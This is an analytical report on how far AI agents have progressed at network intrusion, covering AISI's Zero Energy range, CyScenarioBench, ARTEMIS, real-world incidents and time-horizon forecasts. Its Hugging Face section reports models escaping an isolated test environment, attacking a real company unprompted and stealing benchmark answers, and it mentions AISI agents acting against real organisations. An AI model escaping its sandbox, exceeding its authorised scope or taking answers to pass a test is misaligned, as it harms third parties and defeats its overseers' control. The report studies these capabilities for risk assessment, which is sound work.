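This bears on the second of OpenAI's two conditions for a Critical rating, a novel end-to-end attack on a hardened target. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers its results evidence for that condition. OpenAI's own examples had not shown Astra meeting it. The ratings also match the results, since OpenAI had rated Sol only High and Sol never completed the attack.

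AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the results on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had announced by 1 September, could do the same thing more slowly, so the ability is probably about three months older than the publication date suggests. This affects any trend fitted to these results, because AISI's two reports were nearly eight months apart, while the announcements of Mythos Preview (7 April) and GPT-6 Astra were just under five months apart.

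The five-month figure is uncertain because the models come from different companies. AISI hasn't yet reported results on Zero Energy for any model from Anthropic or Google. Another company's model may have been able to solve it before September, even though Sol failed.

### The head start

The most serious problem with the test is that an error in the network's setup gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Although they still had no login credentials, AISI judged that they had in effect begun from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold.

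A result can still count as Level 2 if the AI system started with a foothold, because breaking in from outside belongs to Level 4. Hired teams sometimes work from a similar position after being given help to get in.

The error matters because it was accidental. Level 2 requires success on more than one network so that the result doesn't depend on a single oversight like this by the builders. If the models' later steps also depended on the error, the result would be better evidence that they can exploit a mistake in a hardened network than that they can defeat the hardening. Real networks also contain mistakes, and finding them is a large part of a red team's work, but a forecaster would need to know how often such mistakes occur before applying the result to other networks.

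Sol's failures suggest that the error did not make the rest easy. Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's single network-attack tasks and presumably had the same head start, but it never reached the goal. AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed that.

From the intended start, GPT-6.2 Astra would first have had to break through the outward-facing machines. If it would do this with probability $q$ and, once inside, reach the goal with probability $r$, its overall success rate would be $qr$. If $r$ is 100%, the rate observed in the test, $q$ must be at least 50% for the model to succeed in half its attempts. If $r$ is 78%, the model would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in every attempt in the test, and $q$ must be at least 64%.

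The test provides no direct evidence about $q$. GPT-6 Astra also had to find its own way in on FrontierCyber, and it solved only 38% of the challenges, so we can't safely assume that $q$ is high. But a model that can compromise hardened internal services would probably do well against outward-facing machines too, and the outer layer may have offered several ways in. GPT-6.2 Astra also had time left for more attempts.

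AISI plans to give the next version of the range two separate starting positions, one outside the network and one with a deliberate foothold inside it, to measure breaking in separately from moving around inside.

### Protections and realism

Zero Energy was also weaker than its design suggests. AISI turned off virtualization-based security, a set of Windows protections that keeps sensitive data such as some stored credentials apart from the rest of the system, because it worked badly on a range made of virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. This omission is more worrying than most because the goal was to recover a credential. The protections might not have blocked the routes the models found, but repeating the test with them on would show whether they do.

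The machines also lacked recent security updates, because AISI had set their software to a version from before September 2026. By the time it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the network was at least ten weeks out of date. This delay matters less than it would have if the models could have looked up the flaws that the missing updates fixed. They had no internet access, and GPT-6 Astra's training data ended before June. It would have had to find a flaw by itself, and the updates would have blocked that attack only if they happened to fix the same flaw.

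Both weaknesses make "hardened" a somewhat generous description. Zero Energy was carefully designed but lacked some important protections. Companies often have to make similar compromises when a security feature conflicts with their other equipment. The results are therefore strong evidence about such networks, but weaker evidence about a fully updated network with every protection switched on. Irregular recorded no success by GPT-6 Astra against fully hardened targets, which supports the same distinction.

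The simulated company's network was also small and entirely on its own premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services to manage identities and security. The company had no real staff to deceive and none of the old, neglected systems that accumulate in a real business. These differences could help or hinder an attacker. A larger network is harder to navigate but has more weak points, and the models could not use passwords stolen from careless employees.

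That is one reason the NCSC treated the result as a practical concern. Peter Haigh argued in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the leading models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Many organisations have weaker security than Zero Energy, so the warning makes sense even if the models would fail against the best-defended ones. However, success against weakly defended organisations would not meet the Level 4 standard.

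The goal was also narrow. The models had to recover an administrator credential, which comes earlier in an attack than the objectives red teams usually have to reach. The difference is probably modest here, because administrative control of the research systems would normally give access to much of their data. But the models did not have to keep that access for weeks or use it undetected, and either requirement could be hard.

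Zero Energy ran automated endpoint protection, so the models faced some resistance that was absent from The Last Ones, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or locked the attacker out. The result is therefore weak evidence about Level 3. The lack of an active defender doesn't weaken it as evidence about Level 2, which assumes there is none.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make a public model refuse or limit help with hacking. This affects estimates of how dangerous the public version is, but not of what AI systems can do. A red team would want the safeguards off too, and OpenAI already offers approved security users a less restricted version through its Daybreak programme.

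The models worked at a disadvantage, with no internet access and no person to steer them. AISI believes that larger budgets or better software around the models could improve the results, and it describes the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems reasonable for the models' ability on Zero Energy, where the older Astra's times could clearly be improved. It would be less reasonable to treat 12 out of 12 as a floor for hardened networks in general, because the models could score much lower on a network with fewer mistakes.

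### CyScenarioBench and AgentCyberRange

Irregular's CyScenarioBench gives some idea of whether the success on Zero Energy would carry over, because it covers many scenarios instead of one network. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% in Irregular's tests, more than double Sol's 27%.

An independent tester also saw a large improvement between the same two models, though a much smaller one than the change from no successes to 11 out of 11. Results from a single network tend to exaggerate progress, because a model can go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding once it can manage the hardest part. An average over many scenarios changes more gradually, since each scenario has its own hardest part. CyScenarioBench is therefore a better measure of the pace of improvement, even though Zero Energy gives a more detailed picture of a single attack.

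The two results also look inconsistent at first. If GPT-6 Astra had a 59% chance in every attempt on any network, its chance of 11 successes in a row would be

$$0.59^{11} \approx 0.3\%$$

A more plausible explanation is that the model solves some scenarios almost every time and others almost never. At the extreme, it would average 59% by always solving 59% of the scenarios and never solving the rest.

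If we assume that each model solves every scenario below a certain difficulty and none above it, we can roughly place Zero Energy among Irregular's scenarios. Sol couldn't solve it, so it would be harder than the easiest 27% of the scenarios. GPT-6 Astra could solve it, so it would be easier than the hardest 41%. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, might then be only moderately difficult by Irregular's standards. This comparison is crude because the tests had different budgets and rules, and a setup error made Zero Energy easier than AISI had intended.

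Astra's middling score on evasion could also explain part of the difference. Astra could fail a scenario that penalises noisy attacks, but Zero Energy had nobody to detect them.

Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 scored 29% and 37% on CyScenarioBench, both closer to Sol than to GPT-6 Astra, so Anthropic's models from the spring and early summer might have struggled on Zero Energy as well. That would support the view that the ability first appeared around September. AISI could check this with its planned tests of other companies' models.

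*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark paper published in June, offers another way to check AISI's findings. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of how AI agents fail at long security tasks, compares the benchmark with earlier ones, which measured penetration testing on realistic individual machines and services. AgentCyberRange extends this to environments with several machines, where the agent has to discover targets, exploit them and continue the attack from the systems it has taken over.

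AgentCyberRange came out before either Astra model, so its original results cannot confirm the jump that AISI saw. If later tests showed the Astra models doing well in its environments, which neither AISI nor SpecterOps designed, their success on Zero Energy would be much less likely to reflect one team's habits or mistakes.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* also points out that several benchmarks record more than whether a model finished. AutoPenBench, for example, sets milestones for each task, and PentestEval scores each stage of a penetration test separately. Such scores show how close a failed attempt came. On The Last Ones, the step count showed that Mythos Preview tended to fail late in the route. A result recorded only as a failure, like Sol's on Zero Energy, could mean that the model had barely started or that it was one step from the goal. The difference matters a lot for forecasting,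 because a model that fails at the last step may need only a small improvement, while one that never gets past the first obstacle could be much further from succeeding.

### How close is Level 2?

Level 2 requires a model to find its own route through more than one hardened network, so repeated success on a single network does not meet it. The 23 successful runs are strong evidence that the Astra models can break into Zero Energy, but they are closer to a single observation about hardened networks in general, because the models faced the same design and the same mistake in every run.

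A simple calculation shows how much one network can tell us. Suppose that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into some fraction of comparable networks, and that before the test every fraction from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. After success on $s$ of $n$ networks, the chance of success on the next one is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

With one success on one network, that is two-thirds. If the setup error made the success worthless as evidence, the estimate would return to one-half. CyScenarioBench gives a similar figure by a different method. If GPT-6 Astra reliably solves some scenarios and never solves others, its average score implies about a 59% chance of solving a new one.

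These estimates all assume that the next network is typical of some group, and they could be too high or too low. GPT-6.2 Astra is faster than the model that scored 59%, and it may be more capable too. But the next range could have the missing protections switched on and not contain the error, which would make it harder than Zero Energy. Its builders will also have seen how the models got through Zero Energy.

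Reaching Level 2 would take only one more success, so testing more networks makes it more likely. With the same starting assumptions, and counting the Zero Energy result in full, GPT-6.2 Astra would have about an 83% chance of breaking into at least one of two further networks, and a 90% chance with three. Level 2 is therefore likely to be reached soon after evaluators build and test enough suitable networks, perhaps without any improvement in the models. Zero Energy alone took five months to build, so the date may depend as much on how quickly AISI and others can build ranges as on how quickly AI companies can improve their models.

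The next version of Zero Energy will probably share much of its design with the original. A success there from a deliberate foothold would remove most of the doubt about the setup error, but it would be weaker evidence about other networks than a success on a range with different builders. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the company for also designing and building the ranges in AISI's earlier multi-step research. If the same specialists worked on all of these networks, the networks may share blind spots, and a model that has learned to exploit one may have an advantage on the others.

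## How do AI systems perform on real networks?

Many different people build real networks, so an AI system can't succeed on them just by learning one design team's habits. But nobody can rerun an attack on a working organisation ten times under identical conditions, which makes the results harder to interpret. AI agents have outscored nine of ten professionals on a university network, found a five-step route through a cloud platform, and broken into a company that no person had told them to attack. None of these results gives a success rate against real organisations, which Level 4 requires.

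### Professionals and AI agents on the same network

The most direct comparison is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, late 2025). Ten security professionals and several AI agents tested a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000, an account with a student's permissions and up to ten hours to work.

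The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. One model supervises the work and creates specialist subagents as needed, and a separate component checks each finding before submission. One version used only GPT-5, and the other combined several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

Each flaw $i$ earned points for technical difficulty, $T_i$, and for severity, $W_i$, so an entrant's total was

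$$S = \sum_i (T_i + W_i)$$

A critical flaw earned 8 points for severity, and an informational finding earned 1. The technical difficulty score combined how hard the flaw was to detect, $D_i$, with how hard it was to exploit, $E_i$. Entrants who exploited the flaw got $D_i + E_i$, and those who only confirmed it existed got $D_i - 0.2E_i$.

| Entrant | Rank of 15 | Score | Submissions | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
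| Best professional | 1 | 111.4 | 13 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 95.2 | 11 | 82% |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 90.0 | 8 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7 | 53.2 | 11 | 55% |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | 7 | 57% |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 25.4 | 3 | 100% |
| CyAgent (a research agent), GPT-5 | 15 | 19.4 | 5 | 80% |

ARTEMIS narrowly took second place and would have come third if the second-best professional had exploited one more critical flaw. The researchers ran each version once and acknowledge that the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The ranking is good evidence that ARTEMIS was among the stronger entrants, but not that it was better than nine in ten professionals.

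ARTEMIS also raised many more false alarms. Only two of the professionals' 71 submissions were invalid, compared with seven of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. The scoring formula doesn't penalize false alarms, although a customer would have to pay someone to check each report. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page. An intruder who makes that mistake partway through an attack will plan the next steps around access that doesn't exist.

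The more successful version of the agent cost more to run. It came second at $59 an hour, about what the average American penetration tester earns, while the $18-an-hour version came seventh and got almost half its submissions wrong. Ten hours of the better version cost about $590, still well below the $2,000 that each participant received. But the agents' costs exclude the time of the researchers who watched them throughout.

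The study's main limitation for this forecast is that it rewarded finding separate flaws and didn't set an objective to reach. Lin and colleagues observed that the best professionals were more likely to use a flaw to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. On one system, where it had trouble with the graphical interface, ARTEMIS submitted minor flaws but missed a critical one that 80% of the professionals found. But it exploited an older server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers wouldn't load its web page.

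When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. That suggests its main weakness was in recognising what was worth pursuing, a skill that matters even more in a long intrusion than in a search for separate flaws.

The conditions were also easier than a red team would face. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Every professional found at least one critical flaw within ten hours, so the network was far from impenetrable. The exercise was a penetration test rather than a red team operation, and it was shorter than most penetration tests, which last one to two weeks.

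### What has changed since ARTEMIS

GPT-6 Astra would probably do much better than the models in the study, but its score on this network is unknown. Only about 12% of the assessments covered in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, an August 2026 survey, compare agents with people, and some of those use competition teams instead of penetration testers.

Anyone designing a new test would also have to choose the software around the model carefully. GPT-5 scored 19.4 in CyAgent, 38.6 in Codex and 53.2 in ARTEMIS. But on Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag tasks, ARTEMIS and CyAgent scored nearly the same, at 48.6% and 45.9%. The software probably matters more on a large network because the agent has to keep working for hours and remember what it has found. Codex, for example, marked its work complete in under 20 minutes.

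Strong results on simulated networks don't guarantee success on live ones either. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review in which researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 studies. One of the best results in the review came from Incalmo, a system for attacking networks of several machines. It reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated environments, while the strongest system it was compared with did so in three. But when Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo with GPT-5 on the university network, it stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing. They attribute this to its rigid plan of tasks.

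The review found that agents can handle separate stages of an attack but often lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between stages. They also accept plausible output as proof that an action worked, as ARTEMIS did with its failed login. In one benchmark it cites, only 31% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. The studies date from 2025 and 2026, so many used weaker models than those that broke into Zero Energy. That break-in suggests newer models have overcome much of this problem, at least on a small network.

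### Authorised tests on real systems

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise that tested models on a separate copy of the cloud platform AISI built for its researchers. The copy held no real data but had the same defences and monitoring as the live platform. The agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that the researcher should not be able to read.

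One model found a way to reach other users' data by chaining five independent steps, using less than £150 in tokens. AISI had not known about the weakness. Its engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

This is better evidence than a planted route on a simulated network, because nobody had designed the weakness for a model to find. It also adds to the ARTEMIS study, which scored individual flaws, by showing that a model can link several steps on a real platform. But the agent started with a legitimate user's access, so the exercise doesn't test whether a model can break in. AISI gives no success rate, so the £150 is the cost of one success, not the average cost of finding such a route.

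The token bill also excludes most of the expense. AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams all took part, and experienced engineers had to sort the findings. The simplest method, asking a model to review the source code, produced the most reports of serious flaws and took the most human time, because many reports were exaggerated or wrong. The agent that worked on the running system gave clearer results, because reaching forbidden data shows that an attack works.

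In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one detected some of its aggressive behaviour. The exercise did not test whether defenders could have used those alerts to stop the agent.

A larger British pilot had similar costs. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings across nine government organisations in a month, for £13,000 in tokens. That is about £32 per finding, but the findings ranged from critical weaknesses to problems that other protections had already contained. People still had to check anything important. The teams were scanning public code rather than attacking networks, so the pilot provides evidence about finding flaws but not about exploiting them in sequence.

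RAND, an American research organisation, studied how much expertise people need to hack with AI. In its first study, people with and without technical backgrounds had up to eight hours to work on hacking challenges with the help of chatbots available in August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same challenges, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

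The person now only had to give simple instructions and deal with frozen processes. But the later study used newer models and also let them run commands themselves, instead of advising a person who might misunderstand or mistype the commands. The results don't show how much each change contributed.

These were capture-the-flag tasks with no active defenders, so the results are not evidence of success on real networks. Sperisen and colleagues infer that novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. That is plausible, since many unpatched systems are no harder to exploit than a capture-the-flag task. Such attacks fall well short of professional red-team work, but this does suggest that the skill of the person instructing these agents no longer limits them.

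### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

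Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. Claude sometimes made up passwords or reported public information as secrets it had extracted.

The AI's share of the work overstates how close the campaign was to running by itself, because the work left to people included the decisions that everything else depended on. If Claude had an 80% chance of making each of these decisions correctly, then without a person to step in, it would make four in a row correctly only 41% of the time and six in a row only 26% of the time.

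Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* similarly concluded that the models of the time still fell short of fully autonomous intrusion, noting that people had kept control of targeting, verification and key decisions. That conclusion was reasonable given the evidence in late 2025, but it was outdated in less than a year.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced in July 2026 that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack as AI-driven "end to end", but the company didn't yet know whose model was involved. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the attack came from its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype.

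OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, the exploit benchmark, using versions less likely to refuse hacking tasks. People had set the task and built what they thought was an isolated test environment, but nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The models escaped the environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and took test solutions from its production database. OpenAI says the models exploited previously unknown flaws in the process.

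The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the Hugging Face intrusion involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to Level 4. The models entered a real company's network from outside, chose their own route and reached their objective without a person making the critical decisions that people still had to make in the 2025 campaign. OpenAI concluded that the abilities models show in simulated tests also apply in the real world.

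However, Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the models, and the company had begun containing the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was slower, taking at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible.

One success is also weak evidence of reliability. OpenAI reports that the models used substantial compute to get out of the test environment, but it doesn't give the cost or the number of failed attempts. A red team has to deliver results on a target the customer chooses, whereas these models picked their own target, and there was reason to expect it held what they were looking for.

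The case looks surprising because Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened simulated network. The stronger prototype may be part of the explanation. It was not Astra, which OpenAI has said had no part in the intrusion. Sol also had no internet access on Zero Energy. A company that runs a large public platform may also offer more ways in than a small network whose builders spent months securing it.

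AISI had a similar incident later that month, this time with a known number of attempts. In 10 of AISI's 122 runs of a hacking challenge, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. That 8% rate measures how often agents went outside the task, so it can't be used to forecast how often such an attack would succeed.

### Criminals and selected successes

The human role varies greatly across reported criminal cases. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransomware attack in which AI agents got through a company's defences. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* compares the result to the work of several red teams over about two weeks. SC Media's *Human attacker uses AI agents to breach enterprise network* reports that a person started the attack, which took less than ten hours and needed no new zero-days.

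The comparison suggests that AI can make an intrusion much faster, but the two-week figure for human attackers is an estimate, not a measurement. Some of the evidence for the AI's role comes from the attacker, who described it during ransom negotiations and may have wanted to seem formidable.

In another case, Unit 42 found that a Chinese-speaking attacker had set up an AI agent to find targets and launch attacks without human help, but the impact that investigators could confirm came from manual exploitation.

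These cases can't be averaged into a success rate, because successes are more likely than failures to become public. Suppose that AI-run attacks succeed with probability $p$, that a success becomes public with probability $a$, and that a failure does so with probability $b$. The share of successes among the public cases is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

An attack method that usually fails could look reliable in the news if successes are publicized more often than failures. In a hypothetical case where 5% of attacks succeed, and half of the successes but only 1% of the failures become public, about 72% of the public cases would be successes.

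Selection can also make AI systems look less capable than they are. The most skilled attackers may never be caught, and a victim who discovers an intrusion may not be able to tell that an AI system carried it out. Hugging Face could tell that its attacker was automated but didn't know which model was involved until OpenAI came forward.

### Do attack statistics show the change?

Statistics on software flaws draw on more than a few famous cases, but they measure something narrower than intrusion. The usual unit is the CVE, a numbered public record of a flaw. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new records in 2026 by 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers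 exploit has held steady at about 1.4%.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploited held steady at 1.4% while the total doubled, so the number exploited rose from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. If attackers had been able to use only a fixed number of flaws each year, the share would have fallen by about half. The 2026 share may still rise, since attackers have had little time to use the flaws published this autumn.

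Other counts show slower growth. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco's security researchers found a 105% rise in published flaws in a year, but only a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of known exploited flaws. On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third.

Google's figures lie in between. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. If the 2026 pace continued, the full-year total would be about 67% higher than in 2025.

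The lists disagree partly because no organisation sees every attack. VulnCheck set up decoy copies of a medical records program and recorded attacks on eight of its flaws (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). Attackers began using five of them within a day of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. None of the program's flaws was on the government list when Baines wrote in December, so growth of 37% may be an underestimate.

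The published total can also rise without anyone finding more flaws, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, gives this as its reason for not dividing exploited flaws by published ones. The number of exploited flaws is a better guide than the share, and it has grown in all three counts.

It is less clear that AI attackers caused the growth. With twice as many published flaws to choose from, attackers could exploit more of them without becoming more skilled. In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). One of its researchers concluded that AI was still helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. Google thinks attackers are getting better at using AI, but it attributes the increase to faster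 use of known, high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in zero-days.

None of these counts measures whether an attacker can link flaws into a route, and they miss intrusions that need no software flaw. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that weaknesses in identity and login systems played a material role in almost 90% of Unit 42's investigations, as attackers increasingly log in with stolen credentials. It also found that the fastest attackers stole data four times as quickly in 2025 as before. Such a speedup would be an early sign of automation, but the figure covers only the fastest cases among one company's clients, and it predates every model that has completed one of AISI's simulated networks.

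## What dates do time-horizon trends give?

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best models' horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters can extend the curve to estimate when models will reach a given task length. For a network intrusion that would take an expert 20 hours, the trends below give dates from May 2026 to November 2029. A model first completed an intrusion of that length in April 2026.

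### How the method works

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the time-horizon method for software tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. For tasks without reliable times, it uses expert estimates. It runs each AI model six times on every task and records which attempts succeed.

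The next step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. Let $p(t)$ be a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

$$\ln\left(\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the odds are even, so $t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80% the odds are four to one, which gives

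$$t_{80} = t_{50} \times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. A model that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would then complete two-hour tasks 80% of the time.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model spends on it, so GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy isn't a time horizon. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

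Finally, the forecaster plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve. If the horizon is $H$ today and doubles every $D$ months, it will reach a target length $L$ at

$$\text{date} = \text{start} + D \times \log_2\left(\frac{L}{H}\right)$$

Going from a one-hour horizon to a 16-hour horizon takes four doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes five months. If the estimated starting horizon is half the true value, the forecast date will be one doubling time too late, however long the target horizon is. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more for longer target horizons, because it recurs with every doubling.

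Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so exponential growth is an observed pattern that the method doesn't guarantee will continue. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. A curve that eventually levels off could also fit the data, but METR has seen no sign of growth slowing, which leaves little basis for estimating where it would level off.

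### How fast horizons have grown

In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (July 2025), the software engineer Sean Peters applied METR's method to hacking. He tested nine models on five benchmarks, with tasks that would take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months.

Six minutes was about a tenth of the horizon METR had found for software. Peters suggests the human completion times he used may explain much of the gap. For the hardest tasks, he used the time of the first team to solve each one in competition, and those teams are probably faster than the professionals METR hired. He estimated most of the other times with help from AI. He also thinks hacking may be harder for models because one wrong step can break an exploit chain with little indication of what went wrong.

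Peters wrote that a six-minute horizon would reach a full week in a little over five years. His own figures imply about four and a half years, since a 168-hour week is 10.7 doublings away and each doubling takes five months.

That November, Peters and Jack Payne announced plans to extend the study with professional time estimates, repeated runs and two benchmarks based on real software flaws. A 2026 study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, closely matches those plans. It uses the original five benchmarks plus the two new ones, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study covered 291 tasks and involved ten security professionals. Lyptus found that time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens per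 task, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 50% horizons of just over three hours.

The two studies roughly agree on how fast horizons have grown recently, but not on how long they are. Extending Peters's trend by eight months, to GPT-5.3 Codex's release in February 2026, gives a horizon of about 18 minutes, while Lyptus measured one ten times as long. Models may have improved faster than Peters's trend, but the new tasks, time estimates and limits probably account for much of the difference. A forecaster therefore shouldn't take the starting horizon from one study and the target from another, although the test below has to do something close to that.

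AISI uses its own suite of self-contained cyber tasks. It timed experts on over a third of them and estimated the times for the rest. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends. AISI couldn't tell how far above, because both models succeeded at nearly all of its longest tasks, which go up to 12 hours.

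METR's software trend has also become steeper. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a revised set of tasks and found a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

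| Trend | Type of task | Doubling time | Best horizon or example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Hacking | 5 months | 6 minutes at 50% |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | Not given |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months since 2024 | 3.2 hours at 50% |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Software | 3.6 months | 27 hours at 50% |

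A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January revision, had already reported that rate. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) used a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no slowdown, though the period covered by the prediction has another year left.

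### Testing the method on a 20-hour attack

The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended simulated network, gives the formula a 20-hour target with a known outcome.

The AISI forecasts start from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes. Twenty hours is 75 times as long, or 6.2 doublings. Those would take 29 months at 4.7 months per doubling, or almost 50 months at eight months per doubling.

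The last row of the next table gives a software comparison. It starts from METR's estimate of a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and uses the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated.

| Trend | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Date for a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 16 minutes at 80%, September 2025 | 8 months | November 2029 |
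| Peters | 6 minutes at 50%, June 2025 | 5 months | August 2028 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 16 minutes at 80%, September 2025 | 4.7 months | March 2028 |
| Lyptus, 2 million tokens | 3.1 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 5.7 months | May 2027 |
| Lyptus, 10 million tokens | 10.5 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 5.7 months | July 2026 |
| METR, software | 12 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 4.2 months | May 2026 |

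Mythos Preview completed the network in three of ten attempts in April 2026, so every forecast was too late, by between one month and more than three and a half years. The range of doubling times that AISI got by leaving out single models gives dates from November 2027 to May 2028, which are also too late. Leaving out single models shows whether one model is distorting the trend, but not whether the trend will continue or measures the right thing.

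METR's near miss was partly luck. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from the low end, the trend reaches 20 hours in October 2026, while at the high end Opus 4.6 had already passed 20 hours when Anthropic released it. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks.

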